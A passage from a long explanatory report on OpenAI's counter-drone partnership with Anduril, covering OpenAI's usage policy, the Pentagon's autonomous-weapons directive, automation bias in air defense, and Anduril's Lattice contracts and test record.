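The strongest argument for the partnership is that drones were killing American soldiers, and a tool that made a failure like the one at Tower 22 even slightly less likely could save lives. Khlaaf's concern about accuracy is the best reply, because a tired crew might trust a fluent summary that left out the attacking drone. Only tests with real operators could show whether the model would prevent more failures than it caused, and the companies have published no such tests.

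If the tests went well and the tool saved lives, the partnership would be a good idea, but that would not make it consistent with the policy. OpenAI's rule against using weapons made no exception for good causes.

### Which reading fits

The work complied with OpenAI's policy if the policy was mainly about not hurting people. Helping a crew stop drones protects people, and as long as the project targeted only drones, it's hard to identify anyone it was meant to injure. The work probably also complied with the ban on developing weapons, provided that the models summarized and explained information and did not improve the interceptors themselves.

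The partnership fitted much less well with the policy's wording on using weapons and destroying property. The companies' stated aim was to help counter-drone systems "respond" as well as detect and assess, and responding often means destroying the drone. A model that helps an operator choose which drone to shoot is helping someone use a weapon. OpenAI could reconcile this with its policy only by assuming an unwritten exception for defense.

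Shoker thinks AI companies deliberately keep their military policies vague so that their leaders can preserve "optionality". Her opinion carries weight because she was close to the process, though she says she draws only on public reporting. There are also more innocent explanations. For example, a few lines written for hundreds of millions of ordinary users were bound to be a poor guide to air defense.

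Under the November 2026 policy, a more straightforward option would be for OpenAI to classify the Anduril work as weapons use, approve an exception because the work protects soldiers, and attach written conditions on crewed aircraft and on where the models run. Outsiders would still need to see those conditions to judge them, and OpenAI has not committed to publishing them.

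## Who decides to fire, and what do the rules on autonomous weapons require?

OpenAI's usage policy sets limits for its customers, but whether a soldier has to approve each shot at a drone depends on military rules. The main American one is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It applies to the department's own offices and commands, so it affects Anduril and OpenAI only through what the military may develop, buy and use.

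People who discuss these rules usually distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each engagement, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can stop a system that may engage by itself. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target and uses neither phrase.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." This includes weapons with a supervisor who can override them. The definition doesn't mention AI, so it covers a gun that follows simple rules and fires at anything fast and close enough, but not a weapon that uses machine learning and waits for a person to pick its target.

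A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software can do almost everything else, including finding and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and guiding the interceptor.

The operator can also select a specific group of targets. The Pentagon's examples include a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. An operator who approves an attack on 12 drones already on the screen has probably selected a group, and the system remains semi-autonomous while it attacks them. If the operator tells the system to attack any Shahed that appears before morning, the system selects its own targets.

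Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Pentagon doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping this wording from 2012 without clarifying it. Michael Horowitz, the former official assigned to update the directive in 2022, said its drafters wanted it to adapt to new technology, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

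Some flexibility is justified because a gun that shoots down mortar shells needs different supervision from a weapon that searches for tanks. But that flexibility also makes it hard to show that any particular design breaks the rule.

Other requirements are easier to check. The display has to make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Trained operators need clear procedures for turning functions on and off. If the system can't finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it has to stop or ask the operator for more input. The Pentagon also wants technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. That could be difficult with a language model, because its stated reasons don't always match its decisions.

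A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." This is wrong if "in the loop" means approving each engagement, because the directive explicitly allows weapons that can engage targets without approval. The official may have meant only that a person is always responsible for using the weapon.

### The senior review and its exemptions

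Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before the military puts it into use, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check the testing, the legal review, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and whether operators can exercise judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need."

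The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon, including one that closely matches a counter-drone system. To qualify, an autonomous weapon has to meet four conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur."
- It selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.
- Its purpose is local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are attacks that leave very little time or involve too many weapons for the defenders to handle.
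- It protects an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.

Defending Tower 22 or Port Shuaiba against drones would easily fit the exemption. The exemption may also cover firing at crewed aircraft, because the military normally counts aircraft as materiel and the directive does not require them to be uncrewed. The rule would therefore do little to reassure the OpenAI employees who worried about crewed aircraft.

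A separate exemption from senior review covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and it doesn't require a supervisor. Anduril's Pulsar jammer could probably jam drones by itself under this exemption.

An exempt weapon still has to go through testing and legal review, and someone has to document why it is exempt. Commanders also can't move it to a use outside the exemption without senior approval. A unit would need that approval, for example, before letting a supervised base-defense system choose enemy trucks to attack. This requirement is a firmer barrier than OpenAI's promise that the work was defensive, but it applies only when the system, rather than an operator, selects the targets.

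### Three possible designs

The table applies the directive's definitions to three roles that the language model might have.

| Role of the language model | Who selects the target | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only summarizes the situation | The operator | Part of a semi-autonomous system | No |
| It ranks threats, and a person approves each shot | The operator, working from the model's list | Semi-autonomous | No |
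| It is part of a system that engages under supervision | The system | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not for defending a staffed base against a sudden or saturating attack; yes for most other uses |

At a staffed base under drone attack, probably none of these designs would need the senior review. The supervised system would need it for attacking vehicles, and perhaps for protecting an empty depot or soldiers on foot, since neither is clearly an installation with personnel or a crewed platform.

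It may be easy to turn a ranking system into a supervised one. If the software can already identify a drone, choose an interceptor and guide it, the remaining step is to change a setting so that it no longer needs approval. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted in July 2026 that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that the military classes them as semi-autonomous only because of its doctrine and policy. The directive permits this because the semi-autonomous exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon.

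Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon has classified a given product. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### How a ranking can shape the decision

An operator who approves every shot may still leave most of the decision to the model. When there isn't time to look at every drone, the model's ranking determines which ones the operator looks at. The operator can reject a bad recommendation, but may never look at a drone ranked last, which may then get through without anyone having decided to ignore it.

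The recommendation also affects how closely the operator checks the target. Suppose a system recommends firing at 100 objects over several months, and five of them are friendly aircraft. An operator who checks every recommendation and catches 80% of the mistakes will stop four of the five shots at friendly aircraft. If the operator has learned to trust the system and checks only a quarter of its recommendations, the expected number stopped falls to one (5 × 0.25 × 0.8). In both cases, the records would show that a person approved every shot fired.

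The best-known example involves Patriot, an American air defense missile system that can fire automatically or wait for its crew. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, soldiers at a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so it looked like an attack on the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

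The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's electronic identification system had probably also failed, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries' procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for heavy missile attacks, but during the main fighting Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a low error rate was dangerous. The board recommended more operator involvement and better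 identification and communications.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after misreading or ignoring correct information from the ship's computer. The Pentagon's investigation found that the Aegis combat system had shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward them.

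Friendly fire was also a problem in the 2026 war with Iran. US Central Command said that in the first days, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, and that all six crew members ejected safely. Central Command didn't blame automation in its initial statement, so the incident is better evidence that mixed attacks can be confusing than that people rely too much on software.

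### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Experiments can isolate the effect of advice better than accident investigations can. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those who knew more were less likely to do so. If soldiers respond the same way, a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse.

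*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which participants tried to remember whether a briefly displayed target was an enemy or a civilian, then decided whether to fire. A robot gave an opinion, which was actually random. When it disagreed with them, participants usually changed their answers, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They weren't trained soldiers and had little other information, so the effect would probably be smaller in a real crew with a camera feed.

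Professional training doesn't remove automation bias, though. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report their trial of 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others. Doctors in both groups had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, while a counter-drone operator may have 20 seconds per drone.

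Diagnosing patients is quite different from air defense, but this trial's advice was fluent text from an OpenAI model, which is closer to the Anduril proposal than Patriot's radar labels are. None of these experiments measured whether a crew with good AI advice would stop more drones overall. Advice that is usually right could save more people than it harms, even if operators sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

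### Approving each shot or supervising the system

The case for letting the system fire under supervision is mainly that an operator may not have time to approve every shot. In the earlier example of 12 drones arriving together, the operator could deal with only five, so the other seven would get through if the system had to wait for approval. Nobody is aboard the drones, and there may be soldiers asleep in the barracks. The Pentagon evidently accepted this argument when it wrote the exemption for saturation attacks. Militaries have also for decades used automatic guns to defend ships against missiles.

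Opponents can reply that supervision at this speed is nominal. A supervisor who wants to check each engagement properly needs about as much time as one who approves each shot, and better displays would shorten both checks equally. But if the operator runs out of time, a system that needs approval holds fire and the drone may hit the base, while a system that is only supervised fires, perhaps at a friendly aircraft.

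Which default is better depends largely on what else is in the sky. Let p be the probability that an object is hostile, D the harm from letting a hostile drone through and M the harm from shooting something friendly. Firing does less expected harm when:

p × D > (1 − p) × M, or equivalently p > M / (M + D)

If a mistaken shot is four times as bad as a missed drone, the system should fire without a further check only when p is above 4/5, or 80%. In the earlier false-alarm example, an alarm had about a 5% chance of being real on an ordinary night and about an 85% chance during a raid, so automatic fire would be justified with the same classifier during the raid but not on the ordinary night. This example is simplified because it treats all mistaken shots as equally bad. Many false alarms are birds, and shooting a bird wastes an interceptor but doesn't kill a pilot.

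How long a supervisor has to intervene also depends on the weapon. If an interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach its target, a supervisor may be able to call it off after launch, as with Roadrunner. Nobody can recall a bullet, so the supervisor of an automatic gun has to step in before it fires. If the gun fires within a second of choosing a target, it's hard to see how the supervisor could end the engagement in time, as the exemption is supposed to require. Critics of nominal supervision could therefore argue that some very fast systems don't qualify for the exemption.

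A commander could combine the two approaches by requiring approval for every shot by default and allowing supervised fire only during a confirmed raid, for a few minutes, within a marked area kept clear of friendly aircraft. The commander would then exercise judgment before the attack, when there is more time. Someone would still have to recognize the raid and turn off the supervised mode afterward.

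Logs could help show whether operators check the system's recommendations before approving them. An operator who accepts 500 in a row and spends less than a second on each probably isn't checking them. But a high approval rate could also mean that the system is very good, so a better test would be to insert some wrong recommendations during exercises and see whether operators reject them.

A language model would probably be too slow to trigger the shots in such a system, but it could influence them, for example if a commander relied on its summary to decide that a raid had begun.

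### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it.

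In the memorandum, Trump called for AI systems that are reliable and controllable, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that the second aim would weaken the first. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons or caused by AI targeting recommendations. The current directive addresses autonomous weapons much more directly than targeting recommendations.

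Other Pentagon policies were already moving toward more AI and faster approvals. In April the department approved a new targeting doctrine that opened the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report on internal documents cited in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). In September Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026).

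In November, Hegseth went further by requiring officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memos cover permission to buy and use equipment and don't appear to change who approves a shot. The refused requests at Tower 22 give him a good argument that delay can be deadly, but an official who wants another month of testing may now hesitate to ask for it.

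In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a database of failures and near misses. These records would make it much easier to study over-reliance.

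The House Armed Services Committee's version would matter more for a language model. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that it would require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That would clearly cover a model that ranks drones, and might cover one that only summarizes. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the requirement a "big change." *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, similarly argues for treating the software that connects the steps of an attack as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that view, Lattice could come under the directive. Both bills were committee drafts, so these provisions would have no force unless the final act included them.

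### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Their group of experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, but it works by consensus, so one country can block the result. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold additional consultations. The secretary-general had already called for a binding treaty by 2026.

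In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group in a joint statement that they were ready to start negotiations based on its draft text, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. The group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026, which also made decisions by consensus. Whatever the conference decided, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force at the end of 2026.

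Countries use their own standards. Britain, one of Anduril's customers, requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove. Both phrases are about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's wording. An allied force could buy the same counter-drone system as the United States but set different rules for when it may fire.

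Even a treaty might permit most counter-drone systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has pressed for binding rules since 2021, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions would include limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of use, and a requirement for effective human supervision. A system that fires only at drones near a base could probably meet most of these conditions, but governments would have to agree on whether a person with a few seconds to intervene is supervising effectively.

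## What has come of the partnership since?

Two years after the announcement, no public evidence shows that any Anduril counter-drone system uses an OpenAI model. Neither company has announced a test, delivery or customer for their joint work, or said that the work has ended. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review considered whether OpenAI's models might be in use in the war with Iran, and it could describe the Anduril project only as a possible example.

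Much more has happened in the past two years with Lattice, the software that the models were meant to be added to. The Army chose it to direct counter-drone weapons, and JIATF-401 made it the common command-and-control software for counter-drone equipment. Lattice's success may have little to do with the partnership.

### What the companies have disclosed

In July 2025, seven months after the announcement, Katrina Mulligan, who worked on OpenAI's government business, spoke on a panel about AI and national security (transcript in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code*, 2025). When the moderator asked what AI models were doing on the battlefield, she answered "we don't know yet" and added that she "would advise that we not start there." She wanted more testing before the military relied on models for warfighting, and suggested starting with military health care.

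That would be an odd answer if OpenAI was about to give a model to soldiers defending a base. It doesn't show that the project had stalled, because Mulligan may have been thinking of models that choose targets, not models that summarize radar tracks. But her examples were treating brain injuries, analyzing intelligence and helping the Pentagon pass an audit, and a working counter-drone assistant would have been an obvious one to include. The closest she came was mentioning demonstrations for officials that covered "drone development", which sounds more like designing drones than stopping them.

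Mulligan also said that developing custom models with government data was not really happening yet, apart from "little glimmers". The companies had said in their press release that models would be trained on Anduril's library of drone data. That library isn't government data, so her remark doesn't strictly cover it, but the remark suggests that specialized military models of any kind were rare in mid-2025.

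OpenAI had put its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a classified government supercomputer for the US national laboratories. Mulligan also said this was the first time the weights had left OpenAI's own infrastructure. If so, Anduril can't have had a leading OpenAI model on its own hardware before then, though it could have used one through the cloud. The companies may have made other arrangements later.

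When OpenAI published its national security principles in July 2026, it wrote that it was expanding its work in "critical defensive areas, particularly cyber and biosecurity." It listed partners in both areas and cited its agreement with the Department of War, but did not mention drone defense or Anduril.

Anduril has said just as little about the partnership. COTS Journal's *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS* carries the company's announcement of its JIATF-401 order in March 2026. Anduril credited Lattice's steady improvement to commercial software practices and lessons from systems already in the field, and didn't mention OpenAI. *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026), a long profile of Schimpf based on interviews and a test-site visit, covers Lattice and the counter-drone business but doesn't mention the partnership either.

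This has several possible explanations. The companies had promised only to explore whether the models were useful, so they may have quietly decided that the models weren't. They could still be working on the project. Or a military customer could be using the result and want to keep it secret.

A secret success seems the least likely of these, though the evidence is thin. OpenAI has publicly discussed its agreement to supply the Pentagon directly, which is far more controversial than protecting soldiers from drones. Announcements about Lattice also tend to name the other companies involved. For example, *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (U.S. Army, 2026) names Palantir and a smaller firm, Raft, as Anduril's partners on a new command network.

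Anduril's way of selling also makes the lack of a product more telling. Schimpf told Garfinkle that he asks customers whether they want a product as it is or would rather wait another year, and that they almost always take it as it is. Anduril therefore wouldn't need a perfect language-model assistant before offering one to the Army.

A disappointing result could easily have stayed private. When a rocket motor exploded at Anduril's Mississippi factory in June 2026, the company confirmed it only after Wired asked, according to The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril’s Mississippi test site* (2026). Few reporters would know to ask about a language model that was too slow or not very helpful.

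### The Army's choice of Lattice

In October 2025, the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose Anduril as the winner of a counter-drone fire control competition. Fire control uses a target's track to work out when and where a weapon should fire, then sends the weapon the data it needs. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) quotes the Army's product manager as saying the competition took place in "a realistic operational environment". The Army's announcement includes no scores and doesn't name the losing companies.

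In November Anduril announced that Lattice would be the fire control platform for the Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver (IBCS-M) program. IBCS is the network that connects the Army's air defense sensors and weapons, and IBCS-M is a more mobile version for use against drones. Anduril said the system would combine sensor data and automate fire control so that one operator could manage several threats at once, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025). Munoz notes in *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme* that Anduril did not disclose the contract's cost or duration.

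Anduril also released some results from a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army test range in Arizona. It said Lattice connected to a previously undisclosed sensor and effector within hours, and made four kills in four live-fire intercepts. This is encouraging, but a system that succeeds only 70% of the time would still get four out of four in about 24% of such trials (0.7^4). The result's value also depends on how fast the targets flew and whether several arrived together.

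The $20 billion figure often attached to Anduril comes from an agreement the Army announced on 13 March 2026. It has a five-year base period and an optional five-year ordering period, and U.S. Army (2026) describes the total as "the maximum potential value, not an obligated amount." Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told reporters, "There's no money attached to it", according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order*. He compared the agreement to an ordering guide that lets any federal buyer choose from Anduril's commercial products.

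The agreement replaced more than 120 separate procurement actions and set terms and prices in advance, which should save weeks of negotiation on each purchase. The Army said the agreement would not replace competition for future programs. Mathews (2026) explains in *A turning point at the Pentagon* that every order will have a firm fixed price, so Anduril must absorb any cost overruns but keeps any savings. That might make Anduril cautious about adding an outside company's model to Lattice if it had to pay for each query.

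The first order was worth $87 million, less than half a percent of the ceiling. JIATF-401 placed it to make Lattice the common command-and-control platform for any system agencies buy through the government's counter-drone marketplace, according to Defense One's *Anduril secures $87M contract for a common counter-unmanned C2 program* (2026). The task force's director, Matt Ross, said testing had shown that the military needed a common system and a visit to Ukraine had confirmed this (Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*). He did not describe the tests or explain how Lattice had compared with other products.

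A common platform reduces the number of connections engineers have to build and maintain. Connecting 20 products directly to one another would take 190 connections (20 × 19 / 2), while connecting each one to shared software takes only 20. With shared software, a base can also replace its radar without reworking everything else.

The main disadvantage is dependence on one company's software. A fault or security hole in Lattice could affect many bases at once, whereas a fault in one brand of radar affects only the bases that use it. Anduril also sells its own sensors, jammers and interceptors, so other manufacturers now have to connect their products to a competitor's platform, which makes the Army's promise of open competition more important.

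### Falcon Peak 26.2

The largest public trial of this arrangement took place at Yuma in September 2026, during Falcon Peak 26.2. This was the fourth in a series of counter-drone exercises run by US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending US territory. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) describes three sets of tests, one for drones that intercept other drones, one for shotgun-based weapons, and one for sensors that detect drones.

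Northern Command chose Yuma because the desert resembles much of the border with Mexico, where cartels use drones to smuggle drugs and watch American troops. A spokesperson said the command wanted to be able to tell hostile drones from hobbyists' drones, and to act within US law. US forces in the Middle East were attacked by Shaheds, whereas a base in the United States may have to deal with a drone that somebody bought online and flew too close by mistake.

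Manufacturers had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data directly into Lattice. Robert Fletcher, who leads the sensor team at Yuma, said that customers usually bring their own version of Lattice and connect other products to it. This time the test organization ran Lattice. At least 20 manufacturers took part. Fletcher put the number of opportunities to intercept a drone at 15 to 30, but it isn't clear whether he meant per manufacturer or in total. If he meant in total, most of the interceptors had only a few chances.

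Officials invited Vincent and a few other reporters to watch the exercise, and she photographed a pile of wreckage from drones brought down during it. She does not report how many intercepts succeeded, how often Lattice mislabeled an object or how long operators took to respond. The exercise therefore shows that the military can require many companies to work through Lattice, but not how well the combined system performs. JIATF-401 may have the detailed results in its repository of test data.

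At a summit in August, nearly a year after the Pentagon set up its counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, Ross said it still had "a ton of work to do" (Vincent, 2026, *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*). Officials at the summit discussed building a national network to watch for drones. Over the past few years, there have been hundreds of unexplained drone flights around the country, some over sensitive military bases.

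### Lattice without OpenAI

None of these contracts or trials shows that an OpenAI model is in use. Anduril and the military emphasize Lattice's ability to combine sensor data and send tasks to weapons, which it had before the partnership began.

Battle Manager, a newer Anduril product, is the closest match to what OpenAI and Anduril promised. Anduril demonstrated it at Valiant Shield 2026, a US military exercise. According to Defence Connect's *Anduril demonstrates AI-powered Battle Manager during Valiant Shield 2026*, it runs on Lattice and shows commanders the state of their weapons, how many interceptors remain and which engagements are possible. It also recommends engagements, but people make the decisions. That would fit the press release's aim of helping operators make faster and more accurate decisions.

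But a recommendation doesn't show what kind of software produced it, and the Hungarian algorithm or something similar could have done the matching. OpenAI could be supplying a language model that explains the recommendation or answers a commander's questions about it, but Defence Connect's description of Battle Manager would also fit a system without one.

The spread of Lattice makes it easier to add a language model later. A model that can read Lattice's tracks could, in principle, work with equipment from all the companies at Falcon Peak. That model could also come from one of OpenAI's competitors, or be an open-weight model that Anduril ran itself. OpenAI's early start may therefore give it little advantage unless the two companies did the training they described in 2024.

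### Performance against real drones

The best-documented success came inside the United States. General Gregory Guillot, the head of Northern Command, told the Senate that a counter-drone system called the Fly-Away Kit had "successfully detected and defeated" small drones over a strategic installation in the first hours of the war with Iran. Military Times (2026) reports that Anduril makes the kit, which uses Lattice for command and control. A Northern Command spokesperson later said the military had used it against multiple drone incursions at a base it did not name, according to DefenseScoop.

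This is better evidence than a planned trial, because the operators didn't control what would arrive. But the public doesn't know how many drones flew over the base or how many got away, so it can't calculate a success rate. The drones were also small, so defeating them is weak evidence of how Lattice would handle a large barrage of Shaheds and missiles.

Garfinkle reports that the military was also using Anduril's air defense systems in the war, alongside those of older manufacturers, and that teams of Anduril employees go to threatened bases to help run them. Schimpf said it was too early to know what the war meant for the company's technology. Neither he nor the Pentagon has published how many drones Anduril's systems stopped.

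The U.S. Marine Corps reported a successful demonstration of the Anvil interceptor at Yuma on 10 March 2026. The operator gives the command to intercept only after someone has designated the track as hostile. The Marines intend Anvil for drones in Groups 1 and 2, the Pentagon's categories for those weighing up to 55 pounds. A Shahed weighs several times as much, so a base in Kuwait would need another defense against Shaheds even if Anvil worked perfectly.

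### Failures in testing

In late November 2025, the Wall Street Journal and Reuters published critical reports on Anduril's products within about a day of each other. The Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) quotes the company in its title. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* covers the Altius, a drone that can carry explosives. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarizes both reports. The replies in the table come mainly from an Anduril blog post, which Chomsky describes in detail in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

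| Date | Product | What happened | Anduril's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Ghost X surveillance drone | Spun and fell during Army training in Germany | Engineers found the cause and fixed it, and soldiers then used the drone in the exercise |
| May 2025 | Drone boats running Lattice | More than a dozen shut down automatically after not following their instructions | A software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed |
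| August 2025 | Anvil interceptor | Crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon | A small fire is to be expected when testing weapons against drones |
| August 2025 | Uncrewed fighter jet | A mechanical problem damaged the engine before a planned test flight | Covered only by its general reply that failures are a tiny fraction of its tests |
| November 2025 | Altius drone | Crashed twice in Air Force tests, once after falling 8,000 feet | Isolated examples among hundreds of tests |

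Only the Anvil is a counter-drone product, but the boats may matter more for drone defense because they ran Lattice. A boat can shut down fairly safely because it floats until somebody tows it in. If the same kind of fault stopped Lattice from sending orders to interceptors during a raid, the base would lose part of its defense.

Anduril acknowledged that early reviews of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, which also uses Lattice, had found security vulnerabilities. The company said they were in the testing environment and that engineers corrected them within weeks. The Army evidently accepted this explanation, because in June 2026 it put Anduril in charge of the system's common data layer.

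Anduril's main defense is that it tests constantly and expects failures. It says more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. This is a reasonable way to develop weapons, because it's much better for an interceptor to crash on a test range than over a barracks. Albergotti (2025) agrees in *Anduril CEO*, writing that Anduril is doing very well if test failures are the biggest criticism of it.

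Anduril hasn't published the figures that would support its argument. Shannon Prior, a spokesperson, said Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments but didn't provide a success rate, according to DroneXL (2025). Flying hours don't measure how often a drone does its job, and neither does a count of tests unless the company also explains what it counts as a failure.

TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a talk show, reports that Palmer Luckey defended Anduril by arguing that the Oregon fire covered 0.0002% of the test site. That figure can't be right as reported, because the fire burned 22 acres, which would make the site 11 million acres, or about a sixth of Oregon. Luckey may have been counting the airspace in which the drones can fly, or somebody may have misplaced a decimal point.

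Schimpf suggested that established defense contractors were behind the bad press, telling Albergotti that they were "gonna fight dirty". He may be right, since competitors have a motive. But Anduril has confirmed several of the incidents, so what they show depends little on who told reporters about them.

The reports from Ukraine are more serious than the crashes on test ranges because the drones were already in combat. Altius and Ghost drones reportedly crashed, missed their targets or struggled against Russian jamming, and Garfinkle writes that Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them. Anduril says Ukraine still uses Altius. Schimpf conceded that Altius, designed for launch from aircraft, had not met Ukraine's need for a cheap drone that troops could launch from the ground. Anduril says it redesigned Ghost after its experience in Ukraine, and that the new version, Ghost X, met new performance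 standards there and in US government jamming tests.

The record of Altius and Ghost shows how much performance can fall when an opponent is trying to interfere. Neither is a counter-drone system, so their record doesn't show that Lattice or Anvil would fail against an attack. The companies would have to test a language model with broken connections and deliberately misleading sensor data before anyone could say it was ready for a base under attack.

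### The AI that the military is buying

JIATF-401 has been buying interceptors as well as software. In May 2026 it gave Perennial Autonomy a three-year contract with a ceiling of $500 million, according to Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract*. The contract covers Merops interceptors, small four-rotor drones called Bumblebees, and Hornet strike drones. US forces in the Middle East were already using all three. Like Anduril's $20 billion, the $500 million is a spending limit and doesn't show how many drones the task force will buy.

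These products rely on computer vision, radio-frequency sensing, jam-resistant communications and what the task force calls autonomous targeting. The task force says people keep the authority to decide on lethal force, but doesn't explain how that works with autonomous targeting. Probably an operator approves the target and the drone then follows it and steers by itself. Under the Pentagon's directive, that would normally make the drone a semi-autonomous weapon.

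Computer vision is useful in an interceptor because, in the last seconds of a chase, the interceptor has to find its target in each new camera image and correct its course many times a second, possibly while an enemy jams its link to the operator. A small vision model on the drone can do this because it only has to locate one object, while a language model would be too slow.

The Perennial contract is therefore fairly strong evidence that the military values AI for guiding interceptors. It is much weaker evidence against the OpenAI partnership, because OpenAI and Anduril proposed to help operators understand an attack, which a better interceptor can't do. A military could sensibly buy both. But in the public contracts so far, JIATF-401 is paying for self-steering interceptors and for Lattice to connect them. The AI agents the task force has described using searched test results to help it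 decide what to buy.

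## What other military work has OpenAI taken on, and under what limits?

OpenAI has disclosed far more about its direct work for the Pentagon than about its work with Anduril. Since June 2025 it has agreed to build prototypes for the military, put ChatGPT on the Pentagon's internal AI platform and run its models on classified networks. It has also reportedly joined a contest to control drone swarms by voice. The limits differ between agreements, so those that would apply to drone defense depend on the agreement under which a model is supplied to the base.

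### The 2025 contracts

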